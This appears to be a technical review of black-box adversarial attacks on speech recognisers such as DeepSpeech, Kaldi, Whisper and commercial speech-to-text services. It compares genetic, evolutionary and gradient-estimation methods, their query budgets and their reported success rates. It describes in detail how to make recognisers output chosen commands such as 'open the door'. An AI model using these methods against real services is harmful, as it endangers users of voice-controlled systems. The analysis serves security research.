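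The route also fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that speech is easier to suppress than to replace. They found that longer original phrases are easier to turn into a given target phrase. They suggest that an attacker can suppress the sounds in a long phrase that the target phrase doesn't need and keep the rest. With a short phrase, the attacker has fewer sounds to keep and has to create new characters.

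The transcripts also show that edit distance is a coarse measure. "E now" and "a eloed" are both 8 edits from "hello world", although the second contains most of "hello" and the final d.

### Estimating gradients for the last two edits

Once the transcript is within two edits of the target, Taori and colleagues stop breeding candidates. They argue that genetic search works well when many different changes would help, but that a nearly finished recording needs only a few changes in the right places. For example, "heloworld" is two edits from "hello world". It lacks a space and a second l, and the second l requires a blank between two frames of l. Adding random noise across the whole recording is an inefficient way to make these edits, and it may damage letters that are already correct.

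The second stage takes the best recording, x′, and tests individual audio samples. It adds a small amount δ to sample i, submits the result and estimates that sample's gradient from the change in the score s:

g_i ≈ (s(x′ + δe_i) − s(x′)) / δ,

where e_i is 1 at sample i and 0 everywhere else. If increasing the sample raises the score, g_i is positive and the attack moves the sample up. If the score falls, the attack moves it down.

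Estimating the gradient by testing every sample of a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries per step. Taori and colleagues instead test 100 randomly chosen samples in each generation, or one in 800. They describe gradient estimation as using more computation to make better-informed changes, but with these settings it uses about as many queries per generation as the genetic stage.

Most of the 100 tests probably provide little useful information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems*, examined DeepSpeech's gradients for a two-second recording. The gradient was close to zero for most samples, and only 5% had a gradient at least 80% as large as the maximum. A set of 100 randomly chosen samples would include about five of these.

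The algorithm checks the transcript's edit distance from the target phrase in every generation and returns to genetic search if a step raises that distance to three. This check uses the transcript, while the rest of the search uses the loss, so a recording whose loss is falling steadily can remain in the genetic stage because no character in its transcript has changed yet.

### 35 exact matches in 100 attacks

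Taori and colleagues tested the attack on the first 100 recordings in the Common Voice test set. For each one, they drew two words at random from the 1,000 most common in English and used them as the target phrase. Each attack ran for up to 3,000 generations.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact matches within 1,000 generations | 22% |
| Exact matches within 3,000 generations | 35% |
| Mean final edit distance | 2.3 |
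| Mean text similarity | 89.25% |

The altered audio also had a 94.6% correlation with the original. The success rate is based on only 100 attacks, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 26% to 45%.

Taori and colleagues suggest that more generations could raise the success rate, at the cost of more noise. But the gains were already slowing. The first 1,000 generations produced 22 successes, and the next 2,000 produced only 13 more. The remaining recordings were presumably harder.

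The mean edit distance of 2.3 includes the 35 successes, which all have a distance of zero. The mean for the 65 failures alone is about 3.5, which is above the two-edit threshold. Many of the failed attacks therefore probably ended in the genetic stage and did not benefit from the final gradient estimation.

The gradient attack of Carlini and Wagner, which always succeeded, used the same 100 recordings and the same recogniser. This is a more informative comparison than 35% against the 87% for single keywords, which came from a different model and task. It suggests that attacks succeed much less often without access to gradients, although the two attacks also differed in their targets and in the noise they added. Wang and colleagues later reran the attack of Taori and colleagues and found that it usually did not succeed within 300,000 queries, while a rerun by Khare and colleagues left a mean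 WER of 5.0.

It is harder to say which parts of the algorithm produced the 35%. Taori and colleagues conclude that combining genetic search with gradient estimation works better than either method alone, but they don't report success rates for the separate methods. They also don't report results without momentum mutation or without the high-pass filter.

### Why 89% text similarity is misleading

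The text similarity of 89.25% is much higher than the success rate of 35%, but its formula divides the edit distance by the length of the original transcript rather than the target.

The reported averages, an edit distance of 2.3 and a similarity of 89.25%, correspond to an original transcript of about 21 characters. A two-word target is usually much shorter. "Hello world", for example, has 11 characters, and dividing 2.3 by 11 instead of 21 lowers the similarity to about 79%.

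The formula overstates similarity even more when an attack fails completely. Suppose an attack only makes the recogniser return an empty transcript, which is 11 edits from "hello world". If the original transcript had 21 characters, the formula gives a similarity of 48%, although the attack has produced none of the target's characters. Dividing by the target's length instead would give 0%. With the original formula and the same 21-character transcript, the average failed attack, at 3.5 edits, would score about 83%.

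Wang and colleagues instead report WER against the target phrase. The two measures can rate the same transcript very differently. If an attack meant to turn "and you know it" into "hello world" had stopped at "heloworld", the formula of Taori and colleagues would give a similarity of 87%, but the WER would be 100% because neither word is right. WER heavily penalizes small spelling mistakes, but a voice assistant may well fail to carry out a command it receives as "heloworld".

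The abstract of the first version of the paper gave the 89.25% similarity figure but omitted the 35% success rate. In their workshop slides, Taori and colleagues wrote beside the similarity figure that the algorithm "could almost always reach the target", although 65 of the 100 attacks had not reached it. Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, report both figures and call the result "satisfying but not perfect".

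### An easier decoder

DeepSpeech normally uses beam search, which follows 500 candidate sequences at a time. Taori and colleagues switched it to greedy decoding, which follows one. They acknowledge that beam search makes the recogniser more robust but report no results with it, so the 35% success rate applies only to DeepSpeech with greedy decoding.

The three-frame example shows how the choice of decoder can determine whether the attack succeeds. Before the mutation, the alignments that produce "a" have a total probability of 0.345, compared with 0.315 for "ab". Both greedy decoding and a full search over phrases would return "a". The mutation lowers the total for "a" to 0.294 and raises the total for "ab" to 0.366. A full search would now return "ab", so the attack would succeed, but greedy decoding still returns "a".

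In this case, the more thorough decoder helps the attacker, because it looks for the phrase with the highest total probability and the CTC loss measures that total for the target. It can also make an attack fail when the right symbol is only narrowly ahead in every frame. Greedy decoding then returns the target, but the many alignments of another phrase may add up to a higher probability. Carlini and Wagner encountered this type of failure with beam search. The attack of Taori and colleagues stops as soon as the greedy transcript is correct, so some of its 35 successes might have failed with the more thorough decoder.

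## How much must the system reveal for the attack to work?

Taori and colleagues ran DeepSpeech on their own machines, so they could read all 7,000 frame probabilities for a five-second recording. A customer of an online speech service receives a transcript and perhaps a few numbers, which are not enough to calculate the CTC loss for a target phrase.

Attackers can still search with less feedback. Khare and colleagues compared the spelling of each returned transcript with the target. The attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) started from a recording that already produced the target phrase and made it sound more and more like the original.

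### From frame probabilities to bare text

The feedback an attacker may receive, from most to least informative, is:

| Feedback | What one query returns | Can the attacker score a chosen target? |
|---|---|---|
| Frame probabilities | 28 numbers for each frame | Yes, any phrase, through the CTC loss |
| Label probabilities | One number for each word the classifier knows | Yes, any word on the list |
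| Confidence | The chosen transcript, with one number for the whole or one for each word | Only if the target is in the response |
| Transcript | Text | No, but the attacker can count the edits between the text and the target |

The first three levels all count as score-only access, but a confidence value is less useful than the other two because it describes only the output the recogniser chose, not the one the attacker is trying to produce.

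### Why a confidence value cannot replace the CTC loss

In the earlier three-frame example, the target was "ab" and the recogniser returned "a". Suppose a service reported the exact total probability of the transcript it returned. The attacker tries two mutations. One changes the last frame, as before, and the other changes the probabilities of a, b and the blank in the first frame to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30:

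| Recording | Transcript | Probability of "a" (visible) | Probability of "ab" (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mutation | "a" | 0.345 | 0.315 |
| Last frame changed | "a" | 0.294 | 0.366 |
| First frame changed | "a" | 0.278 | 0.243 |

Both mutations lower the confidence score that the attacker sees. An attacker who took falling confidence as a sign of progress would prefer the change to the first frame, even though it makes the target phrase less likely. Most of the probability lost by "a" went to phrases that begin with "b".

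The confidence score applies to the target phrase only when the recogniser returns that phrase, and by then the attack has succeeded. If a service also lists alternative transcripts, the target may appear among them before it becomes the top result. This can help only near the end of a search, because a short list contains phrases close to the current top transcript.

### What speech services return in 2026

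Several large providers document some kind of score:

- **OpenAI:** OpenAI's *Create transcription* offers a log probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the returned text, but only with gpt-4o-transcribe and gpt-4o-mini-transcribe. The gpt-transcribe model is not on that list. The older whisper-1 can return an average log probability for each segment.
- **Google:** According to Google Cloud's *google.cloud.speech v2.types.SpeechRecognitionAlternative*, the service sets a confidence between 0 and 1 only for the top transcript, and users should not rely on receiving it. Google Cloud's *Specify word-level accuracy confidence levels* describes an optional value for each word.
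- **Microsoft:** The detailed output described in Microsoft's *get speech recognition results* contains several candidate transcripts with confidence values.
- **Amazon:** AWS's *Alternative transcriptions* describes a confidence score for each version of a transcript. Customers normally receive only the version with the highest score, but can ask for up to ten alternatives.
- **Deepgram and AssemblyAI:** These speech-to-text companies return a confidence for each word and for the transcript as a whole.

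None of these outputs is a table of frame probabilities, and none lets a customer name a phrase and ask how likely it is.

OpenAI's token scores come closest to the quantities inside the model. In one sample response, multiplying the token probabilities gives the whole transcript a probability of about 19%. The other 81% belongs to transcripts that the response does not contain. If the attacker's target were one of them, its probability could be almost anything from zero to 81%.

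Other providers return scores that are further from the probability of a phrase. AssemblyAI's *How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?* says a transcript's confidence is the average of its word scores. Ten words at 0.9 each would give 0.9, whereas multiplying them as independent probabilities would give 0.35. Deepgram's *Understanding word confidence scores* defines its score as a calibrated probability that the word is correct, so about 93% of words scored 0.93 should be right. That score estimates accuracy, but an attacker needs to know how close the model is to making a particular mistake.

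Microsoft's confidence scores do not determine which transcript its service returns. Microsoft's *Speech to text FAQ* advises customers to take the first result even if another has a higher confidence. A confidence score can also be a placeholder. Google's documentation for its Chirp model warned that the returned value "isn't truly a confidence score", according to a post on Google's developer forum, *Chirp Model with Multi Channel Recordings Seems Broken*.

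Whether most commercial services return only the final text depends on which services are counted. *ALIF* stated in 2024 that most do, but that is not true of the six providers above. Of the five speech-to-text services that Zheng and colleagues examined in 2021, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek returned only text, while Google and Microsoft returned scores.

### Evolving audio from transcripts alone

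Khare and colleagues called Taori and colleagues' attack "grey-box" at best because it needs the model's loss function as well as its logits. The CTC loss is a published formula, so the need for logits is the more serious limitation.

Their own attack needs only the transcript. It gives each candidate two fitness values instead of one:

- the edit distance between its transcript and the target text
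- the Euclidean distance between its MFCC features and those of the original recording

The attacker can calculate the second value without the model. The attacker wants both values to be low, but they conflict because changing the transcript usually means changing the audio.

The algorithm compares candidates by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. This avoids adding the two distances together, which would require deciding how much audible change one corrected letter is worth. Suppose candidate A is 2 edits from the target with an MFCC distance of 9, B is 5 edits away with a distance of 4, C is 5 edits away with a distance of 6, and D is 11 edits away with a distance of 1. B dominates C because its transcript is equally close and its audio is closer. No candidate dominates A, B or D, so they form the first Pareto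 front, and C belongs to the second. Switching from one candidate in the first front to another improves one measure but worsens the other.

NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm for problems of this kind, selects candidates from earlier fronts first. Within a front, it uses the crowding distance, which measures how far a candidate is from its neighbours. It keeps isolated candidates over crowded ones, so the population retains a range of compromises. Khare and colleagues define the term the other way round, giving a high crowding distance to a candidate with many neighbours. Combining their definition with the standard rule of preferring high values would reduce variety.

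Each attack began with 100 noisy copies of the recording. Every pair of parents, p and q, produced three children by averaging:

(p + q) / 2, (2p + q) / 3 and (p + 2q) / 3.

Averaging makes the noise quieter. If the parents carry independent noise of equal power, the first child has half that power and the other two have five ninths of it. This improves the audio score, but it also weakens whatever noise was changing the transcript. Mutation then added Gaussian noise to each sample with a probability of 0.005, which changes about 160 samples in a two-second clip. The algorithm ranked parents and children together and kept the best 30. It stopped after 50 generations, or earlier if the Pareto set did not change between two generations.

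Because parents compete with their children, an unlucky mutation cannot eliminate a good recording, as it can in the two earlier genetic attacks. But Pareto ranking also protects useless candidates. D, the almost unaltered recording, stays on the first front as long as nothing sounds closer to the original, even though its transcript is far from the target. When several final candidates remained and none dominated another, Khare and colleagues picked one at random. An attacker who cared mainly about the target phrase would pick the one with the lowest edit distance.

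### Close to the target, but not exact

Khare and colleagues attacked 100 Common Voice recordings on DeepSpeech and Kaldi, another open-source recogniser. They compared NSGA-II with a simpler multi-objective genetic algorithm (MOGA) and reported these mean word errors:

| Attack | Recogniser | MOGA | NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted (lower is better for the attacker) | DeepSpeech | 2.14 | 1.5 |
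| Targeted | Kaldi | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Untargeted (higher is better for the attacker) | DeepSpeech | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Untargeted | Kaldi | 3.9 | 4.68 |

The correlation with the original audio was 0.97 or 0.98 throughout.

The paper calls these numbers word error rates, but they appear to be counts of wrong words. Khare and colleagues give the distance between an original sentence of n words and its target as n to n + 1, or about 5 to 6, which makes sense only if they did not divide by the length of the reference. If so, NSGA-II left DeepSpeech's transcript 1.5 words from the target on average and Kaldi's 3.33 words away, compared with 5.0 in their rerun of the attack by Taori and colleagues.

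The text of the paper gives smaller distances, "1.0 (1.83) words away" for DeepSpeech and Kaldi respectively, and does not explain the difference. DeepSpeech made 0.5 word errors on the unaltered recordings, and subtracting this from 1.5 would give 1.0. But Kaldi made 1.0 word errors on those recordings, and subtracting this from 3.33 gives 2.33, not the reported 1.83.

Neither set of numbers shows that the attack reliably produces the exact target phrase. Each target was at least two words long and at most one word longer than the original, so 3.33 wrong words could be most of a target phrase. Khare and colleagues do not report how often the transcript matched the target exactly. Of their three targeted examples, one succeeded ("a cat"), one had an extra word, and one produced "I love" instead of "that I love you".

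The untargeted attack worked much better. It raised DeepSpeech's errors from 0.5 to 5.4 words, the 980% increase reported in the paper's abstract, so nearly every word of a typical sentence was wrong. Edit distance is more useful in an untargeted search because any changed letter counts as progress, while a targeted search has to find particular letters.

### Starting from the target phrase

Zheng and colleagues also used only the returned text, but their attack, Occam, runs in the opposite direction. It begins with synthetic speech of the target command, made with a text-to-speech service, which the recogniser already transcribes as the attacker wants. The search then brings this recording closer to the original, for example a song, while the transcript stays the same. Occam minimises

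L(y) = D(y, x) if M(y) = t, and +∞ otherwise,

where y is the candidate, x the original recording, M the recogniser, t the target phrase and D the distance between two recordings.

Occam avoids the problem that limited Khare and colleagues. A search that starts from the original audio has to find the target phrase, and a transcript without scores gives it little help. Occam starts with audio that already produces the phrase and only has to preserve it. The attacker can calculate the distance to the original and knows which direction to move in, so each query only has to show whether the transcript still matches the target phrase. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues works on the same principle.

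Occam first tests mixtures of the two recordings, starting with an equal mixture. If that still produces the target transcript, the next mixture contains more of the original. Otherwise, it contains less. Fifteen queries locate a point where the transcript changes, to within 1/32,768 of the distance between the recordings.

There may be several such points. *PhantomSound* (2023), a later attack that uses only the recogniser's final decisions, found that the boundary between outputs is not continuous. The transcript may change to something else, or to nothing, and return to the target further along. A binary search still ends at a working recording, but it may miss one that is closer to the original.

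### How CMA-ES proposes the next recording

From there, Occam uses a variant of the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). This is an evolutionary method, but the variant has no population and no crossover. It keeps one recording, y, and proposes one child at a time:

y_new = y + μ(x − y) + z.

The middle term moves the recording a fraction μ of the way towards the original. The last term, z, is random noise drawn from a normal distribution with covariance σ²C, where σ sets the overall size of the noise and the matrix C sets its shape. The child replaces y if it is closer to the original than y is and still produces the target phrase. Occam can reject a child that is further from the original without querying the target system.

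C is what separates CMA-ES from simple hill climbing. It starts as the identity matrix, so every audio sample receives noise of the same average size. After each success, Occam updates a running record of successful noise, P, and uses it to adjust C:

P ← (1 − c₁)P + √(c₁(2 − c₁)) z/σ,

C ← (1 − c₂)C + c₂PPᵀ,

with c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.001. Future noise becomes larger in directions that have worked before. The genetic algorithms in the earlier attacks remember good noise only by keeping the recordings that contain it. CMA-ES also learns where new noise is likely to help.

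For a five-second clip, a full matrix C would have 80,000 × 80,000 = 6.4 billion entries. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe a diagonal version with one number for each sample. It can learn that some samples tolerate more noise than others, but not that two samples should change together. They attribute the method's success to learning dependencies between samples, but that explanation does not fit the diagonal version well.

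Occam also adjusts μ, which controls the size of the step towards the original. It multiplies μ by 1.5 after a success and by 1.5^(−1/4) after a failure, so four failures cancel one success. The steps therefore grow when more than one child in five succeeds and shrink when fewer do.

### Splitting the recording into smaller problems

Even with a diagonal matrix, 80,000 samples are too many for CMA-ES to handle well at once. Cooperative co-evolution splits them into groups and works on one at a time. Suppose Occam splits a clip into four groups of 20,000 samples. It tries about 30 changes to the first group while the other three keep their best values so far, then moves to the second group. The recogniser always receives a complete recording, since part of one would not produce the target phrase. The method is called "cooperative" because the score of a change in one group depends on the current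 state of the others.

The best grouping is unknown, so Occam alternates between four schemes. One uses a fixed division that preserves the order in time, one assigns samples at random, and two sort them by the variances that CMA-ES has learned. A softmax favours the scheme that recently reduced the distance most, but only weakly, because the reductions enter it as small fractions. If one scheme had a value of 0.05 and the other three had 0.01, the first would have only about a 26% chance of being chosen. Occam also tests half and double the current number of groups and switches if either works better.

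### Fifty successes on five services

Zheng and colleagues tested Occam on five commercial speech-to-text services with ten target commands, including "call my wife", "open the door" and "turn off the light". Each attack used 30,000 queries, or 10,000 on Google. All 50 recordings produced the target command. These are the signal-to-noise ratios for Occam, for an attack that uses CMA-ES without splitting the recording, and for the Boundary Attack:

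| Service | Occam | CMA-ES alone | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15.33 dB | 6.11 dB | 6.80 dB |
| Microsoft | 10.74 dB | 6.60 dB | 8.71 dB |
| Alibaba | 17.84 dB | 7.20 dB | 9.32 dB |
| Tencent | 16.70 dB | 9.14 dB | 11.03 dB |
| iFlytek | 11.22 dB | 6.50 dB | 6.78 dB |
| Average | 14.37 dB | 7.11 dB | 8.53 dB |

The 100% success rate is weak evidence of Occam's quality, because the search starts from a successful example and rejects any that fail. The other two methods also scored 50 out of 50, and so would the synthetic speech with no search. Occam's achievement is the lower noise level. Splitting the recording into groups gained about 7 dB over CMA-ES alone, which cut the noise power to less than a fifth. For untargeted attacks, where 200 queries were enough, Occam and CMA-ES alone performed about equally well.

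At the average signal-to-noise ratio of 14.37 dB, the noise still has nearly 4% of the speech's power, and the ratio varied with the phrase. In a further test on Alibaba's service, all 60 commands succeeded, with ratios from 9 dB for "turn off the window" to 38 dB for "what time is it". The samples are small and the services have changed since 2021, but the results show that a transcript alone was enough to make commercial recognisers output the exact phrase an attacker chose.

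### Does withholding scores protect a recogniser?

Zheng and colleagues argue that providers can easily defeat score-based attacks by withholding scores, which they consider of little use to legitimate customers. Withholding scores would stop the attack of Taori and colleagues, but it is not a general defence against adversarial examples. Zheng and colleagues' own attack, Occam, succeeded on all three services that returned only text, with a higher average ratio (15.25 dB) than on the two that also returned scores (13.04 dB). Occam ignored those scores, so the difference comes from the services themselves.

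Withholding scores can still make an attack noisier. Zheng and colleagues compared three attacks on DeepSpeech, allowing up to 200,000 queries for each recording. The genetic attack of Taori and colleagues succeeded on 3 of 30 recordings, an attack that estimates gradients from the scores succeeded on 19, and Occam, which does not use scores, succeeded on all 30. But the two score-based attacks had average signal-to-noise ratios above 18 dB, compared with 12.65 dB for Occam, so their noise had only about a quarter of the power. The comparison is rough because many of the score-based attempts failed. It suggests that hiding frame probabilities forces the attacker to add louder noise but does not prevent the attack.

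Confidence scores can also help an attacker in ways that do not involve the CTC loss. Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack, used them to select synthetic speech for training a substitute model, which it then attacked in place of the service. When Zheng and colleagues reran the attack, it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts on the two services that returned scores. On the other three, where they left out the selection step, it succeeded in 14 of 30. The difference is small and the services differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the scores mattered.

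Providers have to weigh this uncertain benefit against a loss to their customers. Deepgram recommends using its word scores to find transcription errors, and a customer without them would have to check every word with equal care. Such scores still appear in the 2026 documentation, which suggests that providers do not share the view that they are nearly useless.

A provider could also round the scores. In the earlier keyword classifier example, three copies of a clip gave the target word probabilities of 0.010, 0.013 and 0.008. Rounded to two decimal places, all three become 0.01, and a genetic algorithm cannot rank them. This would slow the early part of a search, when the differences are smallest. An attacker could respond with larger mutations, whose effects survive the rounding, but these would add more noise. Zheng and colleagues did not test rounding against score-based search, but even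 removing every decimal place would leave the attacker with the system's decision, which is all that Occam requires.

Hiding a model's probabilities also gives little protection if its weights are public, because anyone can run the model on their own computer and read every probability it calculates. OpenAI's whisper-1, for instance, runs on a version of Whisper that OpenAI has released as open source.

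## How many queries does it take, and is genetic search a good way to spend them?

A genetic search for a phrase tests a great many candidates, and each one takes a query. Other attacks use the same scores to estimate which changes to the recording would help. On DeepSpeech, these attacks have succeeded more often than genetic search, with fewer queries.

### 300,000 queries for one recording

The attack of Taori and colleagues tests 100 candidates in each generation, so it uses 300,000 queries over 3,000 generations. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives roughly the same figure. For a five-second recording, the attacker submits more than 17 days of audio to alter one sentence.

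The 65 failed attacks each used the full 300,000 queries. With those included, the experiment used roughly 590,000 to 730,000 queries for each of its 35 exact matches, depending on when the successful attacks finished. In their workshop slides, Taori and colleagues list better sample efficiency as future work, because the cost of calls to a paid service "can be prohibitive".

Estimating full gradients by finite differences would take even more queries. Each gradient of a five-second clip would need 80,000, so the genetic attack's entire query budget would cover fewer than four gradients. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on speech ran for up to 5,000 gradient steps, which would take 400 million queries at this rate.

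### Natural evolution strategies

A rough gradient may be enough if the attacker can afford many steps. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, obtained one for image classifiers with natural evolution strategies (NES). NES considers the average score F of many noisy copies of a recording x. If u is random noise with a normal distribution and σ sets its loudness, the gradient of that average is

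∇ E[F(x + σu)] = E[F(x + σu) · u] / σ.

The right-hand side contains no derivative of F. The derivation, which *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) sets out, differentiates the probability distribution of the noise instead, and the attacker knows that distribution. In practice, the attacker tests n noise patterns and averages them, weighting each by its score:

g ≈ (1 / nσ) Σ (F(x + σu_i) − F(x)) · u_i.

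Subtracting F(x), the score of the unaltered recording, makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Suppose one pattern raises the score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.2. NES adds some of the first pattern to the recording and subtracts some of the second. A genetic algorithm would breed from the copy with the first pattern and probably discard the copy with the second, even though the lower score also helps show which changes would raise it.

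Suppose the score responds linearly to small changes, and the attacker tests 100 random noise patterns on a clip of 80,000 samples. The best of the 100 has a cosine of about 0.009 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The weighted average of all 100 has a cosine of about 0.035, so adding it raises the score about four times as much as adding the best pattern at the same loudness. Crossover recovers part of the difference by mixing noise from several good parents.

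Even at 0.035, the estimate is poor. On average, testing 100 random patterns captures no more of the gradient than testing 100 randomly chosen samples one by one, as Taori and colleagues do in their final stage. NES saves queries compared with a full finite-difference gradient because the attacker can take a step after 100 queries instead of 80,000, but each step adds noise to every sample in the recording.

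Bhagoji, He and colleagues, in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, also looked for ways to stop the number of queries from growing with input size. One option is to change a group of samples together and measure the combined effect. With groups of 800, 100 queries cover a five-second clip. But if half the samples in a group should move up and the other half down, their effects cancel and the group appears useless.

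### Finding the samples that matter

The Selective Gradient Estimation Attack (SGEA) chooses which samples to test instead of drawing them at random. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards query-efficient adversarial attacks against automatic speech recognition systems* that it raised the success rate on DeepSpeech from 35% to 98% and used 66% fewer queries. The 35% matches Taori and colleagues' published result. Cutting 300,000 queries by two thirds leaves about 100,000, which is also Fang and colleagues' rough figure for SGEA.

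SGEA uses the results of earlier steps to select a small batch of samples for the next one, but the samples that matter change as the recording changes. Wang and colleagues, the separate group that measured DeepSpeech's gradients, say SGEA is hardly better than random selection late in the search.

Wang and colleagues' attack, the Monte Carlo gradient sign attack (MGSA), relies on their finding that only about 5% of samples have gradients at least 80% as large as the maximum. In a two-second clip of 32,000 samples, an attacker who knew which 1,600 or so these were could change only those, using fewer queries and adding less noise. Wang and colleagues plotted this for one recording and three target phrases, so the percentage may not hold for other recordings. They also used the model's gradients to measure it, whereas an attacker who sees only scores has to find the influential samples through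 queries.

MGSA does this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that computer programs use to choose moves in games such as Go. The tree divides the recording into smaller and smaller groups of samples:

1. Begin with one group that contains every sample.
2. Pick the most promising group and split it at random into eight smaller ones.
3. Test random batches from each new group. For each batch, add a small amount to all its samples, submit the recording and divide the change in loss by the number of samples changed. The average over the batches is the group's score.
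4. Update the scores of the larger groups that contain the new ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the chosen group is small enough, then set it aside and search for another.

The choice in step 2 depends on

V_k = S_k / Σ S_i + α √(2 ln N_p / N_k),

where S_k is the score of group k, the sum covers all groups at the same level, N_k counts the visits to group k and N_p those to the group it came from. The first term favours groups that have scored well, and the second favours groups that the search has rarely visited. The constant α sets the balance between them.

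Four splits reduce the 32,000 samples in a two-second clip to groups of about eight. The published pseudocode uses eight test batches for each new group, so the four splits take 256 queries.

The early splits probably contribute little, because they are random. A random group of 4,000 samples should contain about 200 of the 1,600 influential ones, plus or minus 13, so the eight groups hardly differ. The groups differ much only near the bottom of the tree, where one group of eight samples may contain three influential ones and another none. The measured benefit was also modest: with a budget of 50,000 queries, the attack succeeded 79% of the time with the tree and 71% with randomly selected samples. In a separate test on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the tree cut queries by 22%.

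Once MGSA has selected its samples, it only has to determine whether to move each one up or down, because every step has the same size. It tests the selected samples in small batches and gets more than 80% of these directions right. It also keeps moving the samples that have moved furthest in recent steps.

### Genetic search against its rivals

Wang and colleagues compared seven attacks on DeepSpeech, using 100 clips from LibriSpeech and 100 from Common Voice, each cut to two seconds. The main targets were short phrases such as "OK Google" and "open the door". An attack failed if it did not produce the phrase within 300,000 queries.

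MGSA succeeded on 98% of the LibriSpeech clips and 99% of the Common Voice clips. The genetic attack of Taori and colleagues and a particle swarm attack usually failed. The other four methods, including NES and SGEA, estimated gradients and could reach the target, but with signal-to-noise ratios below 18 dB. Compared with the best earlier methods, MGSA needed 27% fewer queries on average and had a 31% higher signal-to-noise ratio. The 31% figure is hard to interpret because decibels are logarithmic. If the best earlier method had a ratio of 17 dB, a 31% increase would bring it to about 22 dB, which means less than a third as much noise power.

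All the attacks needed more queries for longer targets, such as "call the police for help quickly", but the increase was smaller for MGSA, so its advantage grew.

The particle swarm result is weak evidence about particle swarm search in general, because Wang and colleagues kept the settings from Mun and colleagues' attack, which was designed for a keyword classifier.

### Why did reruns of the genetic attack go so badly?

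Three other groups have rerun the attack of Taori and colleagues on DeepSpeech, and none came close to a reliable attack:

| Who ran it | Recordings | Query limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | 100 | 300,000 | 35 exact matches |
| Khare and colleagues | 100 | Not stated | 5.0 wrong words on average |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30 | 200,000 | 3 successes |
| Wang and colleagues | 200 | 300,000 | Usually failed |

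Wang and colleagues found that the attack usually failed, which may not conflict with the original result, since it also failed in 65 of the 100 original attempts. The query limit was the same, and Wang and colleagues' short targets were about as long as two common words. Their clips lasted only two seconds, which may have made the task harder, since Carlini and Wagner found that longer source phrases are easier to turn into a given target.

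The rerun by Khare and colleagues is more puzzling. Their targets were longer, averaging about four words if the lengths were evenly spread. An attack that made the recogniser output nothing would then leave about four wrong words. The rerun left 5.0 wrong words, so DeepSpeech was probably still transcribing much of the original sentence.

Longer targets explain some of this, but the rerun stopping early seems the more likely cause. Its altered recordings had a correlation of 0.99 with the originals, compared with 0.946 in Taori and colleagues' experiments. If the noise is uncorrelated with the speech, it had about 2% of the speech's power in the rerun and 12% in the original experiments. Since noise builds up over the generations, the rerun either ended much sooner or used much weaker mutations. Khare and colleagues ran their own attack for at most 50 generations. If they applied the same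 limit to the rerun, it used about 5,000 queries, one sixtieth of the original budget.

In Wang and colleagues' attack, each pair of parents has three children. If the 30 survivors of a generation formed 30 pairs, an attack of 50 generations would take about 4,600 queries. Wang and colleagues write that their attack needs more queries than other methods, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 50 generations. It may need far more generations to reach an exact match.

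Zheng and colleagues' result looks worse than the original, which had 22 to 35 successes per hundred by 200,000 queries. With only 30 recordings, chance could account for some of the difference. Even the gradient-estimating attack in the same test, with 19 successes, fell well short of the 98% that SGEA and MGSA reached in their authors' own tests.

Tuning is a further problem. Taori and colleagues do not report the constants that control momentum mutation. Wang and colleagues tested many settings for MGSA, apparently on the same 200 clips they used for the final comparison. They gave the five gradient methods a common learning rate but did not report the settings of the genetic attack. None of these experiments compares a carefully tuned genetic search with an equally well-tuned gradient estimator on recordings not used for tuning.

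Such a test might narrow the gap but probably wouldn't put genetic search ahead. Gradient estimation did better in all the direct comparisons where both methods had the same scores and the same query limit. Taori and colleagues switch to it for the last two edits. An attacker who can read frame probabilities and wants a particular phrase therefore has little reason to rely on genetic search alone.

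### When genetic search is a reasonable choice

*Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022), an overview of the field, calls evolutionary attacks strong but says they still need many queries. Their main advantage is that they work with almost any fitness function. If the attacker sees only a transcript, slightly changing one audio sample almost never changes the text, so finite differences give a gradient of zero. A genetic algorithm can make larger changes and keep the copies whose transcripts are closer to the attacker's goal.

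Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, attacked two newer recognisers, Wav2Vec 2.0 and OpenAI's Whisper. They wanted a single burst of noise that would cause errors in any recording, and applied the attack to maritime radio. The fitness of a noise pattern was the character error rate it caused, summed over a set of training recordings, minus a penalty if the noise was too loud. Whisper can return different transcripts for the same recording, so the fitness is uneven and also varies randomly.

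Reif and colleagues reduced the search by evolving a compressed version of the noise, in which each number sets several neighbouring audio samples. They repeated a four-second block of noise to cover longer recordings, and a compression factor of ten would cut that block from 64,000 numbers to 6,400. Unlike Taori and colleagues, they copied the best candidates unchanged into the next generation.

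The search takes many queries because the attacker must test every noise pattern on every training recording. With 100 patterns and 10 recordings, one generation would take 1,000 queries. But the attacker only has to run the search once and can then add the finished noise to new recordings. The attack is untargeted, so it does not have to make the system output any particular words.

A fitness function without a useful gradient rules out testing samples one by one, but NES could probably still work with it, so genetic search isn't the only option. NES needs only the average score over many noisy copies. That average can change smoothly even when each copy's score changes in jumps, as long as the noise is loud enough to change the transcription of some copies.

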